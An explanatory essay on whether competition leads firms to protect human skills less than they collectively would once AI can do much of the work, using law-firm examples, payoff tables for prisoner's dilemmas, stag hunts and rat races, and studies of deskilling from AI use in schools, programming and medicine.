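# Competitive pressure, AI productivity and long-run human wellbeing: the race argument and its limits

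## The argument and the terms it uses

The race argument is that, once artificial intelligence (AI) can do much of people's work, competition leads firms and states to protect human capacities less than they, or society, would choose together. These capacities are cognitive, such as skill, judgement and persistence, and social, such as forming relationships and handling disagreement. Parts of the argument are old. Plato's Socrates complained that writing would weaken memory, and economists have argued since at least the 1960s about who pays for training. AI adds a tool that can do the tasks beginners used to practise on.

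Suppose two law firms compete for the same clients. Each has a dozen first-year associates and an AI tool that produces a good first draft of a contract in minutes. Each firm must decide whether its associates write first drafts for a partner to correct, or check drafts written by the tool. The pressure to use the tool is strong. Legal Cheek's *Tighter deadlines, fewer billable hours and ‘supercharged’ imposter syndrome* (2026) quotes an anonymous American associate whose bosses expect writs in two hours that used to take a day or two. But writing first drafts also trained associates. In the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The training crisis*, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins trace legal judgement to drafting hundreds of clauses, sitting in dozens of negotiations and having a senior partner harshly criticise the work. A firm that keeps its associates drafting by hand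 charges more or delivers later than its rival, and in five years the lawyers it trained can leave to work for that rival.

### Premises and vocabulary

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

- **P1.** Some AI uses that raise output now weaken capacities later.
- **P2.** Whoever decides bears only part of that loss.
- **P3.** Whoever holds back alone loses ground.
- **P4.** Wages, reputation, liability and voluntary agreements do not close the gap.
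- **Conclusion.** Competition leads firms and states to protect human capacities less than they, or society, would choose together.

The two law firms can also illustrate the vocabulary (the sums are invented).

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human capacities | Cognitive and social abilities | An associate can spot the clause that will cause trouble, and can say so to a partner who disagrees |
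| Externality | A cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decider | One firm stops training and later hires associates whom its rival paid to train |
| Underinvestment | Spending less on protecting a capacity than a stated benchmark | Each firm gives two hours a week to supervised drafting, though both would earn more if both gave five |
| Nash equilibrium | A set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone | Both firms use the tool for every draft, and neither would gain by going back to hand drafting on its own |
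| Dominant strategy | The choice that is best for a player whatever the others do | The tool wins clients from a rival that drafts by hand, and holds on to clients against a rival that does not |
| Discount rate | The rate at which a decider marks down future gains and losses | At 20% a year, a partner counts a £100,000 loss five years away as about £40,000; at 5%, as about £78,000 |
| Pigouvian tax | A tax equal to the cost a decider imposes on others | If each machine-drafted contract costs other people £50 in lost training, the firm pays £50 per contract |

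### What would make each premise true

P1 requires a causal effect in which the gain comes first and the loss follows, in people who would otherwise have kept or gained the ability. One form of loss is deskilling, in which people lose an ability they already had. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a study of endoscopists who were used to AI. Their detection rate for precancerous lesions fell from 28.4% to 22.4% once they worked without it. The associates face the other form, never acquiring the ability.

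P1 matters only if the loss of skill also lasts. In the model in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), a population that relies on AI returns to unaided work only if a lone non-user regains enough skill before switching back. That depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forget. If lawyers could pick up drafting in a month whenever they needed it, P1 would be true but unimportant. P1 also covers only some uses of AI. If a firm puts the time AI saves into feedback, mock hearings and earlier contact with clients, as Legal 500's *AI Is Changing How Lawyers Learn. That Can Be A Good Thing* (2026) recommends, the tool may raise both output and skill.

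P2 would fail if the decision-maker bore the whole loss. In a law firm, the partner decides and the associate bears much of the loss. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who trades the erosion of a worker's skill for output now. In this model, the worker can end up worse off over a lifetime than with no AI. According to the summary in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), this happens when the decision-maker has a shorter time horizon than the worker, or when the firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker. Neither condition involves a rival, so P2 can hold for a monopolist and does not by itself amount to a race.

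Rival employers matter to the argument when workers can leave. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) discusses the economist Gary Becker's 1962 analysis, in which a firm recoups nothing from training that is equally useful elsewhere, because wages rise to what the worker could earn at any other employer. Becker concluded that trainees would then bear the cost and collect the return, leaving no externality. P2 therefore holds here only if there is some further obstacle. For instance, associates with student debts may be unable to afford lower pay during training, or good lawyers may benefit clients and courts in ways that no one's salary reflects.

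For P3 to hold, customers must respond to price and speed and not notice, or not mind, what happens to the associates. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, uses child labour to illustrate the mechanism. One firm hires children and cuts its prices, and its competitors must do the same or lose their business. P3 is also narrower than "firms must adopt AI", because a firm might use AI for every document search and still have its associates draft. P3 requires that holding back on the harmful uses be costly to the firm.

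Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, prove that under fairly weak assumptions the intensity of competition does not affect suppliers' ethical choices. When competition is stronger, acting ethically loses a firm more customers, but margins are also thinner, so the firm loses less profit on each one. The result requires prices that can move freely, and it can fail where a regulator fixes prices or where a highly ethical firm would run at a loss.

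P4 combines several claims, and each could fail separately. Wages would close the gap if associates accepted lower pay from a firm that trains them well. Reputation would help if clients cared how firms train juniors, and National Law Review's *Training the Next Generation of Lawyers in the Age of AI* advises companies to ask their outside law firms how AI fits into that training. Liability would help if a client could trace a bad contract to a training decision made years before, but that would be difficult. Rohde (2026) observes in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that the gains from replacing people with AI are immediate and countable, while the losses are delayed, diffuse and hard to attribute.

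*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows that non-binding promises among firms to limit automation cannot hold when automating is each firm's dominant strategy. But restraint is sometimes profitable. Davies, in *Abstinence from Child Labor and Profit Seeking*, models two firms whose customers differ in how much they value goods made without child labour. Both firms earn more when one abstains and the other does not. A law firm might likewise market itself as the one whose lawyers can draft documents themselves. If such forces close half the gap, the race argument still holds, but the effect it predicts is half as large.

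### Too little, compared with what?

One benchmark is the competitors' joint interest, meaning the level of protection the two firms would choose if they could make a binding agreement and cared only about their combined profits. The other is everyone's interest, which also counts the associates, the clients and the people who will need a competent lawyer in 2045.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas work out both benchmarks for a different harm, in which firms lay off workers who then stop buying what the firms sell. Each of N firms chooses what share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm s and reduces total spending by ℓ, and integration gets harder as the share rises, at a rate k. Each firm bears only ℓ/N of the loss from a task it automates, so it automates a share of (s − ℓ/N)/k. Firms that maximised their joint profit would count the whole loss and automate only (s − ℓ)/k.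 The difference is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which is zero when N is 1 because a monopolist has no rivals to bear part of the loss. A planner who also gives weight to workers' income would automate even less.

With seven firms and the paper's illustrative values (s = 0.7, ℓ = 0.35 and k = 1, where the wage is 1), each firm automates 65% of its tasks. Automating 35% would maximize their joint profit. A planner who puts a weight of one fifth on workers' income and four fifths on profits would choose 17.5%. Competition accounts for the gap between 65% and 35%. The gap between 35% and 17.5% is harm that a monopolist would also do. Harm from lost skills can be split the same way, but these formulas do not carry over to it as they stand, since nobody has measured what fraction of a lost skill falls on the firm that caused it.

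Whether there is a problem can depend on the benchmark. Suppose both law firms would be glad to stop training, because they keep the savings while the harm falls on associates and future clients. There may then be a great deal of underinvestment by the measure of everyone's interest, even though there is none by the measure of the firms' joint interest, and an agreement between the firms would only entrench it. Conversely, because law firms bill by the hour, they could jointly favour hand drafting that clients would rather not pay for. Legal Cheek describes another junior lawyer whose firm pressed for quick work and then for slower work, because it was not billing enough hours.

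### When a lost skill is a loss of wellbeing

In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, Ferdman (2025) distinguishes skills such as basket-weaving, coding and navigating from the core human capacities to know, create, form meaningful relationships and use one's will. Losing a skill may be harmless and can free time to learn something else, but Ferdman argues that losing a core capacity always diminishes a person. The distinction is sound but hard to apply, because people exercise these capacities through particular skills, and it is rarely obvious which skills a capacity depends on.

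Under a more practical test, losing a skill is a harm if people need the skill when the tool fails, if it supports other abilities, or if they value it for itself. How large the harm is remains a separate question. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) uses a similar division for doctors.

Mental arithmetic mostly fails the test. Calculators seldom break, and another is usually within reach. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. This is evidence against the serious worry, which was that pupils who stopped doing sums would get worse at mathematics generally. It is weaker evidence about people who never learn arithmetic, because in a classroom a teacher still decides what pupils practise. The ability to verify a calculation does seem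 worth keeping. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist whom Communications of the ACM interviewed, counts it among the skills society should treat as non-negotiable.

Some people need map reading more than others. A hillwalker with a dead phone needs it badly, while a commuter hardly ever does. Whether it supports a wider sense of direction is an empirical question, though it may. Some people enjoy map reading, but they can keep doing it as a hobby, so their enjoyment gives little reason to restrict anyone's use of satellite navigation.

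The case for preserving human skill is strongest in medical diagnosis. Patients still need diagnoses when the AI system crashes. Sparrow and Hatherley add that many hospitals may come to depend on one system, so that a single fault affects all of them while fewer doctors are able to notice it. Diagnostic skill therefore also helps doctors catch the system's mistakes. Whether doctors and patients value the skill for itself depends on whether medicine is only a means to health or partly a practice of care. The practical reasons for keeping it weaken with time because, as Sparrow and Hatherley expected, doctors' lack of their predecessors' skills matters less as AI becomes more reliable.

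Few people write contract boilerplate for pleasure, and the tool is rarely out of service for long, so the associates' drafting matters almost entirely because of the second condition: lawyers develop judgement by doing it. For this reason, Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, suggested that some lawyers may need to train without AI as it gets better. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) applies the same reasoning beyond work. It treats using a pocket calculator as harmless and having a chatbot write one's first essay as troubling, because the skills to protect are those that make up personal or collective autonomy, such as making informed decisions about one's own life.

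### Productivity is also good for people

Protecting a skill has drawbacks, and they often fall on someone other than the learner. A hospital that has trainees diagnose without the help of a better system may miss a cancer today in order to have a better doctor in ten years. Sparrow and Hatherley think that once a machine gives patients better outcomes, doctors will be obliged to defer to it. In law, Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, told an audience in Sydney that lawyers have "no choice" but to embrace AI, and Neilson (2026), in *‘Work with the grain’*, gives access to justice as one of his reasons. Cheap legal advice improves the wellbeing of people who could not otherwise afford any. Shleifer argues more broadly that competition drives growth and that richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical conduct.

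Some productivity gains do not reach the people doing the work. In an eight-month study, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) saw productivity surge along with mental fatigue and unsustainable hours. Still, the gains can be large, and P1 to P4 allow for them to exceed the losses. The race argument concludes that the outcome is worse than what competitors or society would choose together, which could be true even if AI had left everybody better off than before.

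### Jobs, catastrophe and greed

The race argument is separate from the claim that AI will take people's jobs. Every associate at both firms could keep a well-paid job and never learn to draft. A fall in junior hiring also doesn't show that firms are eroding skills under competitive pressure. In Daily Maverick's *AI is shifting the landscape for legal graduates trying to learn* (2026), Retha Beerman of the South African law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr called AI something of a "red herring" as an explanation for the fall, and pointed to economic conditions and to clients taking work in-house. Both arguments apply when firms cut the jobs in which beginners learn.

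Arguments about AI catastrophe usually start from a system that escapes control or a person who misuses one. The race argument applies even when the tool works exactly as its buyers hoped. Researchers have paid this kind of harm little attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences of 2025 and found ten on threats to cognition and mental health, none of them on deskilling. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) connects concerns about cognition and catastrophe by linking the erosion of thinking skills to "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose their part in running society step by step.

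Greed is the easiest explanation to confuse with competition, because the conduct looks the same from outside. Shleifer argues that people often blame greed for practices that competition spreads, and Rohde likewise holds that capability can be lost without bad faith. One way to tell them apart is to imagine replacing the managing partner with someone who cares a great deal about training. If the new partner can restore hand drafting and the firm carries on much as before, the cause was the old partner's preferences. If clients leave until the new partner gives in, the cause is competition, and better intentions at one firm will not solve the problem.

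## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or rat race: which game the competitors are in

Two law firms may both erode their associates' skills because they are in a trap that each wants to escape, because they distrust each other, or because both are content with the result. Firms in a trap would welcome a common rule that limits both at once, but firms that profit from the harm would not. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what each firm earns under each combination of choices.

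Each firm can protect skills, by having its associates write first drafts, or run them down, by leaving first drafts to the AI tool. Game theorists have a standard letter for each of the four profits that matter:

- T (temptation) is what a firm earns by running skills down while its rival protects them.
- R (reward) is what each earns if both protect skills.
- P (punishment) is what each earns if both run them down. It has nothing to do with premises P1 to P4.
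- S (the sucker's payoff) is what a firm earns by protecting skills alone.

The figures below are invented and stand for millions of pounds a year. Firm A's profit comes first in each cell.

### Three payoff tables

Prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0):

| | B protects skills | B runs them down |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects skills** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A runs them down** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

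If B protects skills, A earns 5 by running its own down and 3 by protecting them. If B runs them down, A earns 1 by doing the same and 0 by protecting them. Running skills down is therefore the dominant strategy for both firms, so each earns 1 when both could have earned 3. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, describes the dilemma as one in which each player's choice affects the other player more than it affects the one choosing. Here, by running skills down, A gains 1 or 2 and reduces B's earnings by 3 or 4.

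Both firms would welcome a common rule. With a fine of more than 2 for running skills down, each firm would do better to protect them whatever its rival did, so neither would pay the fine.

Stag hunt (T = 2, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0):

| | B protects skills | B runs them down |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects skills** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A runs them down** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only T has changed. A firm that runs skills down alone still wins some clients by charging less, but the quality of its work falls without skilled staff, and it loses more than it gains. A now prefers to protect skills if B does, but still prefers to run them down if B does. Both firms protecting skills is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is both running them down. A's best choice depends on the probability, q, that it assigns to B protecting skills. Protecting earns A 3q on average, and running skills down earns 2q + (1 −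 q), so A should protect skills if q is more than one half.

Firms in a stag hunt may need no coercion. Schelling points out that communication can be enough when people are choosing once and for all, because nobody has a reason to make the worse choice if everyone expects the better one. If the worse choice is already the custom, people need an organised switch, as when a country changes the side of the road it drives on. A rule that caused the switch could then lapse without undoing it, whereas firms in a prisoner's dilemma would go back to running skills down as soon as the rule ended.

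Joint exploitation (T = 5, P = 4, R = 3, S = 0):

| | B protects skills | B runs them down |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects skills** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A runs them down** | 5, 0 | 4, 4 |

Running skills down is again each firm's dominant strategy, so an observer would see the same behaviour as in the prisoner's dilemma. But the firms now earn 4 each rather than 3, and other people bear the loss, as in the earlier case of firms glad to stop training. Two makers of homework software could be in the same position, with children bearing the loss. Firms in this position would lobby against a common rule. They would do the same harm if they merged or formed a cartel, so competition does not cause it.

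Suppose each firm that runs skills down does 3 in harm to other people. When both do it, they earn 8 in profit and do 6 in harm, a net gain of 2. If both protected skills, they would earn 6 in profit and do no harm. A Pigouvian tax of 3 would cut T to 2 and P to 1, giving this game the same payoffs as the stag hunt above. Even a correctly set tax might therefore leave both firms running skills down and paying it until each trusted the other to stop.

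A prisoner's dilemma does not always need solving. Schelling warns that the players who would gain from enforced cooperation can be racketeers maintaining a code of silence or conspirators organising a monopoly. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a price war is a prisoner's dilemma for the companies in it but mostly good for their customers.

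### When the firms meet every year

Law firms compete year after year, so each can punish the other. Suppose both firms in the prisoner's dilemma follow the same plan: protect skills for as long as the other firm does, and run them down for good if it ever stops. Let δ be the weight that a firm puts on next year's profit relative to this year's. A firm that keeps to the plan earns R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that cheats earns T once and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping to the plan is at least as profitable if

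R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers in the table, δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A firm with a discount rate of 20% a year has a δ of about 0.83, which is easily enough.

Meeting this condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each firm expects the other to run skills down every year, neither gains by protecting them. Askell and colleagues mention that a repeated dilemma can resemble a stag hunt, and this one does when δ = 0.8. If each firm's profits are averaged over time, with less weight on later years, two firms that follow the plan earn 3 each. A firm that always runs skills down earns 1.8 against a rival that follows the plan, and the rival earns 0.8. If both always run skills down, they earn 1 each. Repetition has in effect lowered T from 5 to 1.8, which is less than the 3 a firm earns when both follow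 the plan. If these are the only two options, a firm can expect to earn more by following the plan as long as it thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the other will too.

The arrangement breaks down if firms cannot see what their rivals are doing. Schelling contrasts snow tyres, which anyone can count by looking around a car park, with tow chains, which sit out of sight in the boot. Training is more like the tow chains, since a firm can't easily find out who wrote a rival's first draft. If B takes five years to discover that A has stopped training, A collects T for five years, so A's choice depends on the weight it gives to profits five years away. At a discount rate of 20%, that weight is about 0.40, as in the earlier example, which is too low to sustain restraint. At a rate of 5%, the weight would be high enough.

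An outside inspector can help an industry regulate itself. Askell and colleagues compare two American self-regulation schemes, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the chemical industry's Responsible Care. Observers generally regard the nuclear scheme as more successful. One possible reason is its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties.

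Restraint is also harder when there are many firms. If there are only two, a firm that retaliates by running down its own skills hurts only the one that cheated, but if there are fifty, it also hurts the firms that kept their word. Schelling asks how many players must hold back before those who do so are better off than if nobody had, and gives the example of a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it. If there are 100 shipowners and 90 agree to sail only a third of the time, 30 of their vessels are out at once, leaving room for the ten who refuse. If there are 120 owners, all of them must join, because a third of 120 is already 40.

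Some projects depend less on how many people contribute. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to make each share affordable, however many others use the light for free. A training school that several law firms paid for might work the same way.

A known final round removes the threat of punishment. Suppose both firms know they will merge in 2030. In the last year before the merger, neither can be punished later for cheating, so both will run skills down. Good behaviour the year before therefore earns nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An uncertain end does less damage because it only lowers δ. If there is a 50% chance each year that better AI will make drafting skill worthless, a δ of 0.83 falls to about 0.42, just too low to sustain cooperation. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that if AI progress is very rapid, developing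 AI safely becomes more like a game played once, and companies have less reason to cooperate.

### Helmets, suits and houses

In some contests, competitors are rewarded for their rank, and extra effort by everyone leaves the ranking unchanged. Schelling's example is ice hockey. In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a blow with a stick, and Newsweek asked why players still went without helmets. Players cited vanity, fear of ridicule and the belief that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One said it was foolish not to wear a helmet but that he went without "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. Green's teammate Don Awrey said he would wear one from then on, whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that he did not. According to a 2005 Taipei Times column on Schelling, players who skate without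 helmets almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote by secret ballot.

Which game the players are in depends on why they leave their helmets off. If a bareheaded player sees better and so has an edge even over opponents in helmets, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the league must keep enforcing its helmet rule. If the only obstacle is ridicule, the game is a stag hunt, because a player whose opponents all wear helmets has no reason to take his off. Schelling adds that a rule can itself change the payoffs. Spectators may think a baseball player timid if he chooses to wear a helmet, but not if his league won't let him bat without one.

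Rat races can also arise inside law firms, even when the firms put no pressure on each other. Suppose two associates are competing for one partnership, worth 8 to whoever gets it. Each can learn to draft by hand or rely on the AI tool and bill more work. An associate who relies on the tool loses skill worth 2. If both learn, each has an even chance of promotion, which is worth 4. If both rely on the tool, their chances are still even, but the lost skill leaves each with 2. If only one relies on the tool, that associate wins the partnership and comes out with 6, and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma (T = 6, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0), and it remains one as long as the lost skill is worth less than half the prize.

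The economist George Akerlof modelled another kind of rat race in 1976, which arises because employers cannot directly observe how able and willing workers are. *A Quantitative Rat-Race Theory of Labor Market Dynamics* (Glover, 2011) explains that firms combine high pay with long hours to separate the more able and willing workers from the rest. For example, keen associates might ideally work 50 hours a week and reluctant ones 40. If a firm pays well for 50 hours, reluctant associates apply too, because the pay is worth ten extra hours to them. The firm therefore asks for 60, which only the keen associates will accept. They end up working ten hours more than they would if the firm could recognise them.

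Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell, extends the idea from work to spending. In his 2004 lecture *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, he describes job candidates who buy expensive suits to impress interviewers. When they all do, each has the same chance of the job as before and less money. A suit is a positional good, one whose value depends heavily on how it compares with other people's. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank 2005) offers two thought experiments. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house among neighbours with 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house among neighbours with 6,000. With holidays, they choose the larger amount, preferring four weeks when others get six to two weeks when others get one.

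Frank concludes that people spend too much on houses and take too little leisure, because they compare houses more than they compare holidays. If they cared equally about rank in both, the appeal of a relatively bigger house would be offset by the pain of a relatively shorter holiday, and there would be no race. Law firms could be in a similar race. Clients can easily compare how fast and cheaply two firms deliver a contract, but they can hardly compare how well the firms train their associates, so both firms may put too much into speed.

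Kashdan and Klein attack Frank's assumptions, including that leisure is much less positional than the things he wants to tax and that people will not find voluntary ways to limit the harm. Such assumptions can matter a lot. *Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position*, a response to Frank and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reports that the two concluded that counting relative position might double the estimated benefits of health and safety regulation. Hypothetical choices between houses are weak evidence for such a figure. The interview suit example doesn't depend on them, because an employer with one vacancy will hire one person however much the applicants spend.

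### Long hours in law firms

The best-known application of Akerlof's model is *Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996), a study of working hours at two large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote associates who are inclined to work very hard. They can't observe that inclination directly, so they look at billable hours. The paper argues that this creates a rat race in which associates work inefficiently long hours. In the paper's model, partners pay associates a fixed salary, divide the remaining profit equally and eventually sell their shares to the next generation. Hard-working recruits are valuable partly because they will pay more for those shares.

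Law firms typically require 1,800 to 2,000 billable hours a year and tie bonuses to exceeding the target, according to Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours*. Surveys suggest that many associates would like to work less, though the figures vary a great deal. In an unscientific survey of 2,377 people for ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, 84.2% of associates said they would accept lower pay for a lower hours requirement. In a 2024 survey of more than 500 of the youngest associates, reported in WorkLife's *Gen Z lawyers grapple with work-life balance reality*, just over half said they would make that trade. But in a survey of millennial lawyers covered by ABA Journal's *Would millennial lawyers trade pay for better work-life balance?*, only 23.1% selected fewer billable hours as something they would give up pay for.

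Even the highest of these percentages would not prove a rat race, because people in many jobs would like shorter hours at lower pay. A better test would be to ask associates whether they would cut their hours if everyone else did, and then whether they would do it alone. If far more said yes to the joint cut, the likely reason would be concern about their rank among colleagues.

A rival explanation is that the long hours do more good than harm. *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017) treats an associate's early years as an audition. Neither the firm nor the associate knows at the start whether the associate would make a good partner, and both learn more when the associate does more work. If good partners are valuable enough, even a planner with everyone's interests in mind would choose heavy workloads and dismiss associates who failed the audition.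 Barlevy and Neal point out that in the model used by Landers and colleagues, every associate becomes a partner and nobody leaves, unlike in a real law firm. They also find that lawyers who leave private practice or the partnership track after about ten years cut their hours substantially, often while their hourly earnings rise. This is consistent with the audition explanation, but people who dropped out of a rat race would cut their hours too.

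Which of these explanations is right affects the game firms play when they adopt AI. If Barlevy and Neal are right, a firm that gives its associates' tasks to an AI tool loses its best way of finding future partners. The firm bears that loss itself, which lowers T and moves the game from a prisoner's dilemma towards a stag hunt. If long hours are mostly a rat race, the firm loses much less by handing over the work.

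### When rivals can be expected to cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, ask when AI companies would cooperate by investing enough in safety, security and social benefit. Their answer applies to any pair of rivals. In the notation used here, a firm should cooperate if

qR + (1 − q)S > qT + (1 − q)P,

where q is again the probability that the other firm will cooperate. From this they derive five conditions that favour cooperation. The law-firm examples are added here.

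| Condition | What changes | Example for the law firms |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | q rises | Each firm lets an outsider check how much drafting its associates do |
| Shared upside | R rises | Clients pay more when the whole profession is well trained |
| Low exposure | S rises | A grant covers part of the cost of training |
| Low advantage | T falls | Clients can sue a firm whose untrained staff make mistakes |
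| Shared downside | P falls | Insurers raise premiums for everyone if standards drop |

The conditions depend on one another. In the prisoner's dilemma above, protecting skills earns 3q and running them down earns 4q + 1, which is larger for every possible q. Trust therefore can't make protecting skills the better choice unless the payoffs also change. If T falls to 2, protecting skills earns more whenever trust, q, is above one half.

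Not every favourable change leads both firms to cooperate. If a grant raises S from 0 to 2 and nothing else changes, each firm does best by protecting skills only when the other runs them down. The more A trusts B to protect skills, the less willing A is to protect them. Askell and colleagues make an exception for games of this kind. Davies's model of child labour has a similar outcome, in which both firms earn more when only one of them abstains.

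The paper also explains why companies in older industries do not all race to the bottom on safety, even where speed is profitable. Drug companies gain by reaching the market early, but regulation, liability and customers have made them bear more of the cost of a dangerous product. Among AI companies, Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leaders are close together, because saving a little time can then change who is ahead.

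### Checking the payoffs

People often call competition over AI a prisoner's dilemma without checking the payoffs. The label fits only if a company does best by racing while the others hold back (T), second best if all hold back (R), third best if all race (P), and worst if it alone holds back (S). Any part of this ranking can fail. T is high where the first company to finish takes most of the market, but Askell and colleagues concede that there may be no first-mover advantage in AI, and cite researchers who argue that latecomers often do better. They describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios and leave open whether an AI race would be a collective action problem.

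Mistaking one game for another can also do damage. A firm in a stag hunt that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma will expect its rival to run down its workers' skills, and will then do the same. The rival will see this and conclude that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders can also make a mistake by offering to help an industry coordinate when its members are already doing what suits them all.

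Firms seldom publish their payoffs, but three questions usually narrow the matter down.

1. **Would the competitors be better off if all of them protected skills than if none did?** If not, the game is joint exploitation, and a rule will have to be imposed over their objections. Secret ballots like the hockey players' are good evidence. Public requests for regulation, such as Microsoft's on facial recognition, are weaker evidence, because a large company may favour a rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

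2. **If all the others protected skills, would one competitor gain by running them down?** If so, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the competitors need enforcement or a long future in which they can watch one another. If not, it is a stag hunt, and they mainly need assurance. It helps to look at what firms do after a rule lapses, or in places where their rivals already train people well.

3. **When everyone runs skills down, does anyone outside the contest gain?** In a pure rat race nobody does, so a limit costs outsiders nothing. The two associates competing for a partnership come close to this, because the firm will promote one of them either way. The two firms competing for clients do not, because the clients get cheaper contracts, and a rule that protected the associates' skills would take some of that saving away.

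## Does using AI weaken skill and persistence?

The payoff tables for the two law firms all depend on P1, the assumption that associates who leave first drafts to an AI tool become worse lawyers. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption on schoolchildren, programmers, doctors and people paid to do fractions online. Several studies found worse unaided performance after AI use, some found no change, and some found an improvement.

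A low score without AI can mean three different things.

- **Deskilling.** A doctor who used to spot small growths in the bowel now misses them. To show this, a study must compare people with their own earlier performance, and with similar people who did not use AI.
- **Never learning.** An associate never becomes able to draft a contract. The right comparison is with beginners who practised in some other way.
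- **Lower effort on the day.** Someone still has the ability but does not bother to use it, perhaps because a helpful tool has just disappeared. If so, paying for correct answers should close the gap.

Only the first two are losses of skill. But persistence is also one of the capacities in the race argument, so lower effort would count if it became a habit.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish school

The clearest case of AI raising output and reducing learning comes from a high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions held in late 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops.

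The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some had only their books and notes, while others also had an unrestricted chatbot much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a guard-railed version of the same chatbot. Teachers had given it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and it was instructed to offer hints and withhold answers. The table shows average scores out of 100, adjusted for students' earlier grades and other differences.

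| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guard-railed chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The chatbot with guardrails more than doubled practice scores and had little effect on exam scores.

Students most often asked the unrestricted chatbot for the answer, and Bastani and colleagues concluded that students did worse mainly because they had used it as a crutch. Another possible explanation was that students learned the chatbot's mistakes, since it was right only 51% of the time, much less often than a current model would be. To check, the researchers compared problems it often got wrong with problems it usually got right. Logical errors, by far the more common kind, made no clear difference to the harm.

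This is evidence that students did not learn the skill in the first place. The exam came straight after the practice, so it measures what they learned in a single session, not whether they were behind at the end of the year. The guard-railed chatbot both had the correct answers and withheld them, so comparing it with the unrestricted one does not separate the effects of those two differences. Students with the unrestricted chatbot did not think they had learned less, which bears on P4 because people who do not notice a loss will not ask for higher wages to make up for it.

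### Programmers, fractions and logic puzzles

Adults can also learn less when AI does the task they are trying to learn. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Contractor and Reyes (2026) report in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that those who had an AI assistant scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Developers who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who delegated the work, but they chose their own approach and may have been keener from the start. The sample was small. Because the library was new to everyone, the experiment shows that developers learned less, not that they lost skills they already had.

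*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu and colleagues, describes three experiments that measured how often people gave up as well as how often they got things wrong. In the first, 354 people from an online research site worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that already had the solutions. The chatbot group then lost access without warning, and everyone got three more problems. The chatbot group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

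The first experiment has a serious attrition problem. Its analysis dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People who could not do fractions were dropped if they worked alone, but could stay in if the chatbot answered for them. The two rules removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the chatbot, so the group working alone lost many of its weakest members while the chatbot group kept them. If everyone who was dropped had solved none of the last three problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%. That assumption is extreme, but the first experiment is weak evidence by itself.

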